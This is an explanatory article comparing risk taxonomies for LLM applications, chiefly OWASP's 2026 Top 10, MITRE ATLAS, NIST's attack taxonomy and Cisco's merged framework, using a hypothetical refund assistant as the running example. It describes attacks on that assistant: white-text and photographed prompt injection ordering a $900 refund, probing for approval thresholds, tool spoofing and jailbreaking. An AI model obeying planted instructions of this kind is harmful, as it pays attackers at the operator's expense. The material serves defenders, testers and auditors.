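# Risk taxonomies for LLM applications and how well they cover images, audio and video

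## What is a risk taxonomy for LLM applications?

A risk taxonomy for LLM applications is a set of named and defined categories of what can go wrong in software that calls a large language model (LLM). The application also includes the prompts, data stores, tools and interface around the model, and a failure can start in any of them. Developers use the categories to decide what to defend, and testers and auditors use them to decide what to check. The best-known set is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance. OWASP (2026) published the current edition on August 3, 2026.

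### An assistant that can issue refunds

Suppose a kitchen appliance shop runs an assistant for its customer service staff. The assistant reads customer email, searches company documents for the relevant policy, drafts a reply, and can issue a refund.

- The input channel is the connection to the mailbox, which passes each new message to the application.
- The system prompt is the developer's standing text, which sets out the assistant's role and the refund rules.
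- The retrieval store holds the company documents in an index that finds passages by closeness of meaning (software turns each passage into a list of numbers, an embedding, and fetches the passages whose numbers lie nearest to the question's).
- The model takes in all of this text and produces more text.
- The refund tool is ordinary code that moves money when the model's output contains a request in the right format.
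- The output renderer displays the draft reply in a clerk's browser.

*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, divides a generic AI system into a training environment and an operation environment. Everything in the bullets belongs to the operation environment. The shop may never see the training environment, but it inherits any problems that arose when someone else trained the model.

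Now a customer emails a complaint about a kettle that ends with an instruction, in white letters on a white background, to refund $900 to a certain account. The application joins the system prompt, the email and the retrieved policy into one sequence, the context window, and sends it to the model. A database can separate commands from values, and a browser can separate markup from text. But a model receives everything in one stream with no such separation, as Respan (2026), a company that sells testing tools for AI agents, explains in its guide to the list. The model may therefore treat the white text like the developer's rules and produce a refund request, which the refund tool then pays.

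This is prompt injection, which is input that makes a model depart from its developer's instructions. It is indirect here because the instruction comes from content the model reads, not from the clerk using the assistant. In an interview with ReversingLabs, Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo concluded that every countermeasure lowers an attack's chance of success "without reaching zero".

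People often use five words about such a case as if they were interchangeable.

A risk is the possibility of a harmful outcome, such as a stranger getting the assistant to pay out money that the shop does not owe.

A weakness is a type of flaw in code or design that isn't tied to a particular product. One example is code that carries out a payment without checking it against an order. MITRE, an American nonprofit, catalogs weaknesses in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) maps OWASP's LLM risks onto CWE entries, treating the OWASP entries as high-level threats and the CWE entries as their root causes.

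A vulnerability is a specific exploitable flaw in a specific product. For example, version 2.3 of the refund plug-in the shop bought might not check that the money goes back to the card used for the purchase.

An advisory is the notice in which the supplier describes that flaw and lists the affected versions.

An incident is an event in which harm or a breach occurred or nearly occurred. For example, somebody collects the $900, or a clerk notices just in time to prevent it.

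None of these guarantees the next. A researcher may find the flaw and the supplier may fix it before anyone exploits it, which leaves an advisory but no incident. An incident can also occur without an attacker, a faulty software version or anything for a supplier to announce, for example if the assistant invents a 90-day return period and the shop ends up honoring it.

Published work does not always distinguish between incidents, vulnerabilities and risks. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, describe a corpus of 7,714 incidents, but three of their four sources (CVE, GHSA and OSV) are databases of vulnerabilities and advisories. Only AIAAIC collects harms from AI systems. Similarly, OWASP's introduction to the 2023 edition calls the ten entries vulnerabilities, although they are categories of risk rather than flaws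 in particular products.

### Taxonomies and ranked lists

A taxonomy is meant to sort everything in its scope. A reader can test one by picking any failure of the refund assistant and checking whether it fits a category, and preferably only one.

Unlike a taxonomy, a ranked list deliberately covers only a few categories, in order of priority. For the 2023 edition of OWASP's list, contributors described 43 threats and then voted to choose ten, so a threat can be real and still be missing from the list. For the 2026 edition, project leads Lambros and Wilson labeled their records against a taxonomy of 20 entries, but the published list again has ten.

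A tester who finds no problems under any of the ten headings has learned only about those ten categories, and perhaps not about all of them. Anyone who can chat with the assistant can test some categories, but others, such as poisoned training data, require access to the systems that built the model. Respan advises testers to report any category they could not reach as untested rather than passed.

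The entries of a ranked list may also overlap. The $900 refund is a case of Prompt Injection, which is how the attacker got in, and also of Excessive Agency, which is why the trick cost money. Excessive Agency is OWASP's name for giving a model-driven application more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. According to DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), the new edition arranges the ten risks in three concentric rings. The outer ring holds the points of entry (prompt injection, supply chain and poisoning), the middle ring holds four entries that carry or amplify an attack, and the center holds the damage (leaked data, runaway consumption and misinformation). One attack can easily involve an entry from each ring. This isn't a problem for a team deciding what to fix first, but anyone counting incidents by category has to decide which entry the refund belongs under.

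Schemes that aim to be complete also have overlapping entries. NIST, the American standards institute, publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Kiribuchi and colleagues found that two of its entries, Indirect Prompt Injection and Misaligned Outputs, describe identical attacks in terms of different objectives. Model Poisoning appears in the taxonomy under three identifiers.

### Application risks, attack techniques and content categories

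The schemes in use sort different things, and OWASP's list sorts risks to an application. OWASP addresses it to developers, architects, security teams and security executives, and each entry includes attack scenarios and countermeasures. The list helps them decide where to spend effort first. The shop's developers, for example, might conclude from it that they should cap refunds before improving the email filter. The list has no legal force, and CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* points out that it is not a compliance framework. According to Respan, auditors and corporate buyers still treat OWASP's material as a baseline, and it appears in procurement questionnaires and audit findings.

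Some risk taxonomies are catalogs of attack techniques. MITRE ATLAS takes its structure from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalog for conventional computer intrusion. It groups techniques (the methods attackers use) under tactics (the goals they pursue) and links them to documented cases. NIST's taxonomy divides attacks first by the type of system, predictive or generative, and then by the attacker's objective, such as making the system unavailable or extracting private data. These catalogs suit security professionals who model an adversary or plan a simulated attack (red teaming) and need to decide which attacks to try and which to watch for.

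A catalog of techniques usually has finer categories than a list of risks. Kiribuchi and colleagues match their single category of prompt injection to six entries in NIST's taxonomy and four in ATLAS. The four ATLAS entries include jailbreaks, system prompt extraction and the planting of text in a retrieval store. They also write that the 2025 OWASP list gives little insight into what an attacker must be able to do. This criticism is fair, though they acknowledge that OWASP did not set out to classify attackers' methods.

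A content category is a class of harmful input or output, such as hate speech, sexual imagery or instructions for building a weapon. A moderation filter checks messages against these categories, and its operator decides which categories to block and how strictly. A safety benchmark, a standard set of test prompts, measures how often a model produces material in each category, and a developer can use the result to decide whether the model is fit for release.

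The refund assistant shows that these schemes are poor substitutes for one another. A content filter is meant to catch a reply that insults the customer, but a polite reply that accompanies a fraudulent $900 payment contains nothing for it to flag.

The makers of these schemes publish crosswalks, which are tables that match one scheme's categories to another's. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes an appendix to the new edition that maps the ten risks to nine outside frameworks. These include ATLAS, CWE and two NIST documents on managing AI risk, but not NIST's taxonomy of attacks.

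### The ten OWASP entries of 2026

The one-line meanings in this table summarize the descriptions of each entry from Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* and from Respan, with some details from SC Media.

| Entry | Plain meaning |
|---|---|
| LLM01:2026 Prompt Injection | Input makes the model behave in ways the developer did not intend. |
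| LLM02:2026 Sensitive Information Disclosure | Confidential data gets out through a channel that nobody authorized. |
| LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency | The application has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, so a bad output becomes a damaging action. |
| LLM04:2026 Supply Chain | A model, dataset or add-on from outside is compromised, or is not what its label describes. |
| LLM05:2026 Data and Model Poisoning | Somebody tampers with data or with the model itself to change how the model behaves. |
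| LLM06:2026 Unbounded Consumption | Uncontrolled use of the model runs up costs, degrades the service or lets an attacker copy the model. |
| LLM07:2026 Misinformation | Wrong or unsupported output looks credible enough for a person or a program to act on it. |
| LLM08:2026 Hidden Context Exposure | An outsider extracts or reconstructs instructions and settings that the application gives the model but does not show to users. |
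| LLM09:2026 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws in similarity search let an attacker steer what the model reads or recover data from the store. |
| LLM10:2026 Improper Output Handling | Another component uses the model's output without checking it first. |

The edition year is part of a risk's identifier. In the 2025 edition, LLM06 was Excessive Agency, so an old audit report that cites only "LLM06" will mislead a reader using the new list.

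Some neighboring entries are easy to confuse. OWASP distinguishes Improper Output Handling, where the output is unsafe to use, from Misinformation, where it is wrong. If the assistant's draft contains a script and the clerk's browser runs it, the failure is improper output handling, even if the text around the script is accurate. The invented 90-day return period is misinformation, and cleaning up the format would not catch it.

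Vector and Embedding Weaknesses and prompt injection can both involve a retrieved document, but according to Respan, many attacks in the first category work even when the document contains no instructions. For example, the shop's supplier might keep several companies' documents in one shared store. SC Media notes that an attacker may then be able to infer things about another customer's documents, even where users have to log in.

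In Hidden Context Exposure, an outsider learns how an application works, rather than obtaining the private data leaked in Sensitive Information Disclosure. For example, a customer who asks enough innocent-looking questions may learn that refunds under $200 go through without human approval, and could then keep fraudulent requests below that amount. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, an article for the security company Akamai, calls this kind of probing reconnaissance and says it can reveal details such as permissions, roles and workflow rules.

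Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes the project leads as saying that the LLM list deals with a model as a component inside an application. Once the model becomes "an actor", with tools to call and memory that lasts between sessions, the risk is covered by a companion list, the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The two lists overlap more than this wording suggests. The refund assistant has a tool, so it falls under the companion list, but it also falls under Excessive Agency, which stayed in the LLM list and is largely about tools. According to Respan, OWASP advises reading both lists.

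### Systems that read media and systems that produce it

So far the assistant has handled only text, but customers with a broken kettle like to send a photograph, and some prefer to leave a voice message.

A multimodal input system takes images, audio or video as input, and a multimodal generative system produces any of these as output. A system can be either or both. An assistant that takes photographs and answers in writing is only a multimodal input system, a program that draws pictures from written descriptions is only a multimodal generative system, and a telephone assistant that takes in and produces speech is both.

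On the input side, the photograph can carry the refund instruction, as the white text did, if the customer writes it on a card and photographs the card beside the kettle. This is cross-modal injection, which means prompt injection carried by an image, audio or video, or split between one of these and text. The 2026 edition has no separate category for it and, as Help Net Security reports, places it under Prompt Injection. Media also cost money to process, and Invicti lists multimodal requests among the factors that multiply the cost of a single malicious input. This risk falls under Unbounded Consumption.

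Some deceptive pictures are not injections, though. A doctored photograph of a cracked kettle, for example, contains no instruction. If the assistant pays out because of the photograph, it has followed its developer's rules but relied on false evidence.

Other problems arise if the shop lets the assistant make pictures and spoken replies. A user could ask for a sexual image of one of the shop's employees, or for a message in the voice of somebody's grandmother. These requests can cause harm without a hidden instruction or any breach of the refund tool or the company documents, and the person harmed may never have used the application. Content categories address whether such a picture or recording should exist at all, and a filter that checks only text cannot determine that for a picture.

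A telephone assistant needs checks on both the audio it receives and the audio it produces during the same call. An instruction may be playing in the background while the caller speaks, and the reply may use someone's voice without their consent.

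## How are the taxonomies built?

Whether a taxonomy covers an instruction in a photograph or a copied voice depends partly on how its developers looked for risks. Some asked practitioners what worried them and took a vote. Others collected known attacks, reviewed the research literature or merged existing taxonomies. These methods turn up different risks and give different people a say in the result.

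### Nominating risks and voting on them

The vote that cut 43 threats to ten for OWASP's first LLM list, the 2023 edition, was part of a longer process. According to OWASP, the team had nearly 500 experts, of whom more than 125 contributed actively. They worked in four steps:

1. Members brainstormed for a month and wrote up the threats.
2. They voted in several rounds until ten remained.
3. A sub-team took over each of the ten and refined its examples, attack scenarios and prevention tips.
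4. The public reviewed the drafts.

The main advantage of this method is speed. Companies were already building chatbots into products, but there was little history of incidents to study because chatbots had reached a mass market only in late 2022. An engineer who tricks a test system into revealing its prompt can nominate that risk the same week, without waiting for someone to suffer a loss. Prompt injection ranked first in the 2023 list and in both editions since.

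But people vote for a threat for different reasons. It may be common, or potentially disastrous, or the thing they spent last month fixing, and the tally treats all these votes alike. Voters may also underrate failures that land on somebody else's desk. If the refund assistant invents a 90-day return period, the complaint goes to customer service and perhaps never reaches the security team. (When OWASP checked its 2026 vote against incidents, Misinformation ranked much higher in the records than in the vote.)

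OWASP (2024) released the 2025 edition in November 2024. The project leads based this edition on practitioners' judgment too, as ReversingLabs reports, and incident data entered the ranking only in 2026. In Respan's comparison with the previous edition, System Prompt Leakage and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses are new, while two older entries lost their places. OWASP folded Model Theft into Unbounded Consumption and divided Insecure Plugin Design between Excessive Agency and Supply Chain. It also replaced Overreliance, which is a mistake by the user, with Misinformation, which is a fault in the output. The list has only ten places, so OWASP has to merge or remove entries to add new ones, even if people still steal models and trust chatbots too much.

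The contributors in 2023 came from AI companies, security companies, software vendors, cloud providers, hardware makers and universities, so many of them worked for firms that sell either LLMs or protection for them. The project's leaders have similar employers. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, is chief AI and product officer at the security company Exabeam, according to OWASP (2026). His co-lead Rock Lambros is director of AI standards and governance at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, according to his biography on OWASP's *Top 10 List for LLM & GenAI*. When the 2026 edition moved Excessive Agency up to third, Zenity's chief technology officer said this "tells enterprises where to start".

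Zenity has a commercial interest in that entry, but this is weak evidence of bias because the incident data also supported the promotion. Earlier editions had no such check. OWASP also has sponsors, and in September 2026 it announced four new ones, all companies. They joined after the list came out, so their sponsorship is unlikely to explain its ranking.

### Collecting attacks

MITRE builds ATLAS from attacks that someone has carried out, at least in a laboratory. According to *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary entry from the training company CyberDefenders, every technique needs support from published research or a documented incident. The entry traces the catalog back to the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix of 2020.

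This sets a fairly low bar, because one successful laboratory experiment is enough. To show users how strong the evidence is, MITRE added a maturity level to each technique in version 5.0.0. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three:

- Feasible means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated means that it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
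- Realized means that a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

The use of white text in the customer's email counts as "feasible" once a researcher has fooled a model with it in the laboratory. It is "demonstrated" once testers hired by the shop have used it to get a realistic copy of the assistant to pay out, and "realized" once a thief has used it to take $900 from the shop. "Realized" doesn't indicate how often thieves succeed, so a technique that worked once can have the same label as one that works every day.

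ATLAS also contains case studies, which describe particular attacks and break them down into techniques. Not all of these attacks were real incidents, although CyberDefenders calls them real attacks on real systems. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID, 2024) describes a batch of new case studies as based on real attacks "or realistic red teaming exercises". Anyone counting incidents therefore has to read the case studies and remove the exercises first.

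Two of the real attacks show how varied the material is. In one, described in a MITRE (2023) fact sheet, attackers deceived a facial recognition system at a foreign tax authority and caused losses of over $77 million. The other, ShadowRay, involved Ray, software that runs AI workloads across many machines. One of Ray's interfaces accepted jobs without checking whether the sender was authorized to submit them. Security scans left this out because of a dispute about whether it was a vulnerability or a feature. For seven months, unknown attackers used it to run their own jobs on other people's systems and steal sensitive information. A catalog of attacks has an advantage over a database of vulnerabilities in such cases, because its editors can record what the attackers did without first deciding whether the software was faulty.

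ATLAS has grown quickly. The next table gives MITRE's counts for version 5.0.0, the counts for version 5.1.0 from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, and an undated set from the training body EC-Council. The EC-Council counts are higher than the others in almost every column.

| Version | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0.0 (September 2025) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
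| 5.1.0 (November 2025) | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| Undated count by EC-Council | 16 | 170 | not separate | 35 | 57 |

The figure of 170 probably includes sub-techniques, because techniques and sub-techniques already totaled 140 in version 5.1.0. CyberDefenders gives the current release as 2026.05, dated May 27, 2026. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now publishes a release every month, so several more have probably followed. MITRE has also started issuing rapid reports on major incidents, so it can add new kinds of attack without a long delay.

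Somebody has to submit an attack before ATLAS can add it. Kiribuchi and colleagues found five kinds of attack in the research literature with no counterpart in the version of ATLAS they examined, including prompt stealing and Rowhammer, which flips bits in a computer's memory chips. All five rested on published research, so the admission rule can't explain why they were missing, and it's more likely that nobody had submitted them.

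ATLAS also omits failures that involve no adversary, because its purpose is to describe adversaries. The invented 90-day return period is one such failure, so the catalog does not cover it, however much it costs the shop.

Security companies have a reason to submit case studies, because publishing an attack gets them attention, while victims often prefer to keep quiet. When MITRE accepted a case study from Trend Micro, the company announced that only 31 had been accepted since 2020, called its contribution "both rare and highly impactful" and mentioned its own security platform in the same passage. Zenity helped develop the AI agent techniques that MITRE added to ATLAS in version 5.0.0, and it also employs a leader of the OWASP list, so the two schemes' shared emphasis on agents is not entirely independent.

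Companies other than security vendors also contribute. Cunningham and Dotter thank sixteen companies for contributing to a project that added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. Five of the sixteen are banks, and the others include a hospital operator and Siemens. These companies have to defend their own AI systems, so they have a reason to want the catalog to be accurate.

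### Reviewing the literature

NIST's taxonomy of attacks is based on a review of published papers. Kiribuchi and colleagues report that the 2025 edition (AI 100-2e2025) draws on over 400 references, traces attacks from the first ideas to the latest research, and includes a glossary.

The editors arranged all this by type of system and attacker's objective. An attacker may want to make a system unavailable, corrupt its results (integrity) or extract private information, as Cisco explains in a summary. These three objectives apply both to predictive systems, which classify or forecast, and to generative ones. For generative systems the editors add misuse, which means getting the system to do something its makers wanted to prevent. Kiribuchi and colleagues also list supply chain attacks among NIST's objectives. These fit awkwardly, because a supply chain is a route into a system and an attacker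 who uses it still has one of the other objectives.

A literature review can identify an attack long before criminals use it. In an energy-latency attack, for example, the attacker writes inputs that make a model use far more time and electricity than usual. NIST gives this attack a separate entry. A shop that pays for every request to its assistant has good reason to care about it, whether or not anyone has tried it on a shop.

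Academic papers are less helpful on crude but effective attacks. Kiribuchi and colleagues think Code Injection and Adversarial Fine-tuning deserve attention, and NIST's report covers neither. They match Code Injection to entries in MITRE's ATLAS on unsafe model files and hidden payloads. Booby-trapped files are an old trick in computer security and perhaps of little interest to machine learning researchers, which may be why MITRE's practitioners included them and NIST's literature review did not. Adversarial Fine-tuning (further training that makes a model misbehave) was also missing from ATLAS. OWASP added a similar attack, fine-tuning subversion, to the poisoning entry of its 2026 list.

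NIST has no security product to sell, but its material still reflects the interests of researchers, who need new results to publish and can only experiment on models they have access to. Kiribuchi and colleagues point out, for example, that older surveys of the field dealt mostly with predictive systems. Their guide isn't an independent check on NIST's choices because, as they acknowledge, their analysis drew substantially on the sources cited in NIST's report.

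The MIT AI Risk Repository collects the risks named in published frameworks of AI risk. It codes each risk by cause (whether a human or an AI brings it about, whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment) and by domain, such as privy or misinformation. This is a good way to find risks that security specialists tend to leave out, such as damage to people's jobs. But a risk enters the database only after someone has put it in a framework. If thirty frameworks contain the same risk, it may be common, or their authors may just have read one another's work.

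### Merging existing schemes

A company that already has OWASP's list, ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy on its shelf might reasonably want one scheme instead of three. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, set out to provide it. They compared the existing schemes, listed what they considered gaps, and arranged the combined material in four levels:

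- The 19 objectives are what an attacker wants to achieve.
- The 40 techniques are methods of achieving it.
- The 112 subtechniques are variants of those methods.
- The procedures are the exact tools, code and steps. Chang and colleagues don't catalog them, because they are too numerous and change too fast.

For example, one objective is impersonation, and its only technique has two subtechniques. In one of these, Trusted Agent Spoofing, an attacker registers a malicious tool under the same name as a legitimate one and gives it higher priority. If an attacker did this to the refund tool, the assistant would send its payment requests to the attacker's program, even though the prompt and the model had not changed.

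The framework also contains 25 content categories, which Cisco's team built separately by combining categories from research, datasets, published standards and existing filters. Sixteen of the 25 belong to a group called Safety Harms and Toxicity, which ranges from profanity to weapons. The rest cover hacking, false or unauthorized advice, intellectual property and privacy. The framework has entries for attacks through images, audio and video as well.

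Putting attacks and content in one scheme lets a tester combine them. Chang and colleagues suggest checking whether each way of jailbreaking a model (getting it to ignore its safety rules) can produce each kind of harmful content. Their appendix lists five jailbreak subtechniques and 25 content categories, which makes 125 combinations. A team that used a separate attack catalog and content policy might never list these combinations.

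The merger also counts kinds of content as methods of attack. Cisco's 112 subtechniques are meant to be "detailed implementation patterns" of attack, but 25 of them are the content categories. These include profanity, which is not a way of attacking a system, and hallucination, which can happen without an attacker. Leaving out those 25 makes for a fairer comparison with the 56 subtechniques in ATLAS 5.1.0, although the two teams may still have divided their material at different levels of detail.

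Each technique also has to go under a single objective, although many serve several. For instance, Chang and colleagues put Detection Evasion under Supply Chain Compromise but explain that it can help with nearly every other objective. The shop's developers might skip the supply chain entries because they buy their model from a large provider, and would then miss Detection Evasion too.

Some identifiers have one meaning in the report's text and another in its appendix:

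| Identifier | Meaning in the text | Meaning in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| AITech-1.3 | Multi-Agent Prompt Injection | Goal Manipulation |
| AITech-7.3 | Token Source Manipulation | Data Source Abuse and Manipulation |
| OB-002 | Data theft | Jailbreak |
| OB-005 | System manipulation | Persistence |

These look like remnants of an earlier draft, but they can mislead readers. Chang and colleagues recommend OB-005, System Manipulation, to companies working on the EU AI Act's accuracy and security requirements. In the appendix, however, OB-005 is Persistence, which is about how an attacker keeps a foothold in an agent's memory or configuration. The appendix links to an online version that Cisco keeps up to date, which is safer to cite, with the date.

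Merging existing taxonomies reveals few risks that all of them missed, because the people doing the merging have no special source of information about risks that nobody has described yet. They are good at spotting a gap in one taxonomy that another fills. Chang and colleagues fairly point out that ATLAS relies on documented attacks rather than possible future scenarios, although its "feasible" level does include attacks that no criminal has used.

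Cisco's web page for its *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework* presents the framework under the heading of AI Defense, one of the company's AI security products. A broad taxonomy is useful to a company that sells broad protection, because customers may want to buy protection against each category. One criterion for choosing the content categories was "viability of detection", so harms that a filter can recognize were more likely to be included. That makes sense for a team that has to enforce the categories, but it means that a harm's absence from the taxonomy is poor evidence that it is unimportant.

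### Crosswalks

Since no single method finds every risk, organizations often use several schemes and need to translate between them. Suppose the shop's security team tracks attacks by ATLAS technique, but a corporate customer's questionnaire asks how the shop handles OWASP's ten risks. A crosswalk lets the team look up which techniques correspond to each risk and answer from its existing records.

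The appendix to OWASP's 2026 list is a crosswalk of this kind. According to Invicti, it maps the list to nine frameworks, including ATLAS, CWE, two NIST documents, MITRE's ATT&CK and the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix. The other three are OWASP's own publications on agents, data security and vulnerability scoring, so the usual description, "external frameworks", is slightly inaccurate. OWASP has also released a GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk, which links its guidance to established standards for security, risk and compliance.

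A match in such a table rarely means that two categories are the same. In the crosswalk by Kiribuchi and colleagues, their single category of data poisoning corresponds to five NIST entries, while NIST's Reconstruction corresponds to three of their attacks, including model inversion. If someone translates a recorded case of model inversion into NIST's terms, a person translating it back can't tell which of the three attacks was recorded.

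People also have to judge each match, and they disagree. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took unusual care over this in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. To find out which losses insurers publicly say they cover, they compared 55 threats, drawn mainly from OWASP and MITRE, with 26 insurance products and exclusions, making 1,430 pairs. Three people coded every pair independently under written rules, then discussed their disagreements. If they still couldn't agree, they chose the more cautious answer.

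Even so, Leung and colleagues warn that the number 55 partly reflects how finely the catalogs divide threats. For example, they list direct and indirect prompt injection as two threats but write that, for insurance purposes, the two almost always occur together. The distinction may therefore matter little to an insurer, even though it matters a great deal to the developer of an email filter.

Crosswalks also go out of date. In the 2025 edition, OWASP put links to other frameworks in each entry. The 2026 appendix cites fixed versions instead, so a reader can always see what a match meant when OWASP made it, but the other frameworks keep changing. MITRE releases a new version of ATLAS every month, and in April 2026 it split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, as MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records. If an older crosswalk points to Defense Evasion, someone now has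 to go through those entries and decide which new tactic each one belongs to.

### When the numbers change

OWASP's identifiers change meaning between editions because an entry's number is also its rank. The following table shows Respan's comparison of the editions, rearranged by entry number.

| Number | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection |
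| LLM02 | Insecure Output Handling | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| LLM03 | Training Data Poisoning | Supply Chain | Excessive Agency |
| LLM04 | Model Denial of Service | Data and Model Poisoning | Supply Chain |
| LLM05 | Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Improper Output Handling | Data and Model Poisoning |
| LLM06 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Excessive Agency | Unbounded Consumption |
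| LLM07 | Insecure Plugin Design | System Prompt Leakage | Misinformation |
| LLM08 | Excessive Agency | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Hidden Context Exposure |
| LLM09 | Overreliance | Misinformation | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |
| LLM10 | Model Theft | Unbounded Consumption | Improper Output Handling |

Only LLM01 has kept its meaning in every version of the list, and LLM05 has had three unrelated meanings. If a tester found in 2025 that the clerk's browser runs scripts contained in the assistant's drafts, and filed this as "LLM05, open", an engineer who checks the current list today will read the ticket as Data and Model Poisoning. She may spend a week checking the company documents for tampering, find nothing and close the ticket without fixing the browser problem.

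Such records are easy to create. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, publishes sample documentation titled *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications*. It tells users to give every LLM security risk exactly one code and lists the codes without a year, as LLM01, LLM02 and so on. The page names the 2025 edition as its authority, but the edition is lost when somebody copies only the code into a ticket or spreadsheet.

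An earlier taxonomy from Cisco contains a better reference. It matches the generation of harmful system commands to "LLM05:2025 - Improper Output Handling", which is still unambiguous because it includes the year and the name. The same row also cites an ATLAS technique, AML.T0053, as LLM Plugin Compromise. MITRE has since renamed that technique AI Agent Tool Invocation, but lists the change as an update to an existing technique, so the number should still lead to the right entry. ATLAS numbers don't express a ranking, so MITRE has no need to reassign them when priorities change.

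## What happened when OWASP checked its vote against incidents?

Prompt Injection came first in OWASP's 2026 top ten because practitioners voted it first and their vote counted for most of the ranking. On incident records alone, it would not have made the list. Misinformation ranked near the top in the incident records but near the bottom in the vote, and it finished seventh. OWASP had not compared its vote with incident records for earlier editions.

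### From 7,714 records to a ranking

Press and vendor accounts, several of which quote the 2026 document, agree on the main steps. ReversingLabs gives the fullest version, partly in the words of Steve Wilson, the list's founder:

1. Hundreds of practitioners judged which risks matter most, as in earlier years.
2. The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI systems.
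3. It built classifiers, which are programs that read each record and sort it, and these found 6,639 records with enough detail to use.
4. It combined the two sources, with a weight of three quarters for the vote and one quarter for the records.

Since many of these items are notices of flaws, "records" is a safer word than OWASP's "incidents".

The classifiers left out 1,075 records, or 14 percent, which could bias the counts if these vague records differ from the detailed ones in other ways. For example, a record might read only "shop's chatbot refunded $900 in error", without saying whether a customer tricked the chatbot or it made a mistake on its own. If the project dropped many records like that, it undercounted risks that are hard to recognize from the outside, such as prompt injection.

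A classifier can also put a detailed record in the wrong category. The usual check is to have people sort some of the same records. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot of this check for a tracker that uses LLMs to sort reports from the AI Incident Database. Two experts read reports independently, and the researchers compared the results from eight LLMs with theirs. The accounts of OWASP's ranking don't include a rate of agreement between its classifiers and human readers, so it's hard to know how far to trust the count for any one category.

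The records got only a quarter of the weight because, according to project leads quoted by Help Net Security, the list is "a consensus product" and "one noisy year of data" should not overturn the judgment of the people doing the work. ReversingLabs reports that the leads wanted the records to be able to move an entry by a tier where belief and evidence differed widely, but not to rewrite the list.

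These are two separate reasons with different consequences. If noise is the problem, the records should get more weight as better ones accumulate. If the list is a consensus product by design, more data won't change that. Neither reason justifies 25 percent over 15 or 40, so the figure is also a judgment.

The vote still accounts for three quarters of the ranking, so Cyber Security News overstates the role of the incident data when it describes the new edition as "directly grounded" in it.

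### Which entries moved

The table lists the entries in order of how far they rose or fell. The last column gives what the published accounts report about the vote and the records, though they report nothing for half of the entries.

| Entry | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Change | Vote and records in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded Consumption | 10 | 6 | up 4 | Practitioners drove the rise |
| Excessive Agency | 6 | 3 | up 3 | Both supported the rise |
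| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | up 2 | Low in the vote, high in the records |
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | none | First in the vote, outside the top ten in the records |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | 2 | none | Vote and records agreed |
| Supply Chain | 3 | 4 | down 1 | Not reported |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | 5 | down 1 | Not reported |
| Hidden Context Exposure (System Prompt Leakage in 2025) | 7 | 8 | down 1 | Not reported |
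| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | 9 | down 1 | Not reported |
| Improper Output Handling | 5 | 10 | down 5 | Not reported |

Unbounded Consumption rose the most, from tenth to sixth. Invicti's article reports that move but calls Excessive Agency's three-place climb to third the biggest on the list. Respan calls Excessive Agency's climb the most consequential, which may well be right, since a team that works down the list from the top will reach third place long before sixth.

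Three of the ten entries rose and one fell to the bottom, while the other six are in the same order as in 2025. Respan also writes that almost everything moved, and eight entries do have a new number, but some of those changed only because other entries moved. Supply Chain, for example, dropped to fourth only because Excessive Agency passed it.

Improper Output Handling's fall is harder to explain. Advait Patel, who created OWASP DockSec, told ReversingLabs that it fell because everything above it became more urgent, not because output handling became safe. OWASP widened the entry, which now covers display software that fetches links automatically and control codes that a model sends to a programmer's terminal. But all five entries that ranked below it in 2025 now rank above it, so Patel's explanation requires all five to have become more urgent. They include Vector and Embedding Weaknesses,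 whose scope OWASP left unchanged, according to Invicti. A simpler explanation may be that voters worried less about output handling than before, or that few of the records involved it.

Help Net Security attributes the rise of Unbounded Consumption to practitioners, who now give more weight to running out of money or computing capacity. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that a single request to an agent can turn into dozens or hundreds of operations, because the agent may reason at length, call other services, run code and retry failed steps. Suppose the refund assistant's order lookup stops responding one evening and the assistant keeps retrying until morning. The shop would get a large bill, but this is unlikely to appear in a public database.

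The best argument for giving the vote a large weight is that practitioners see bills like this one and can vote accordingly, while anyone who relies on public records will miss them.

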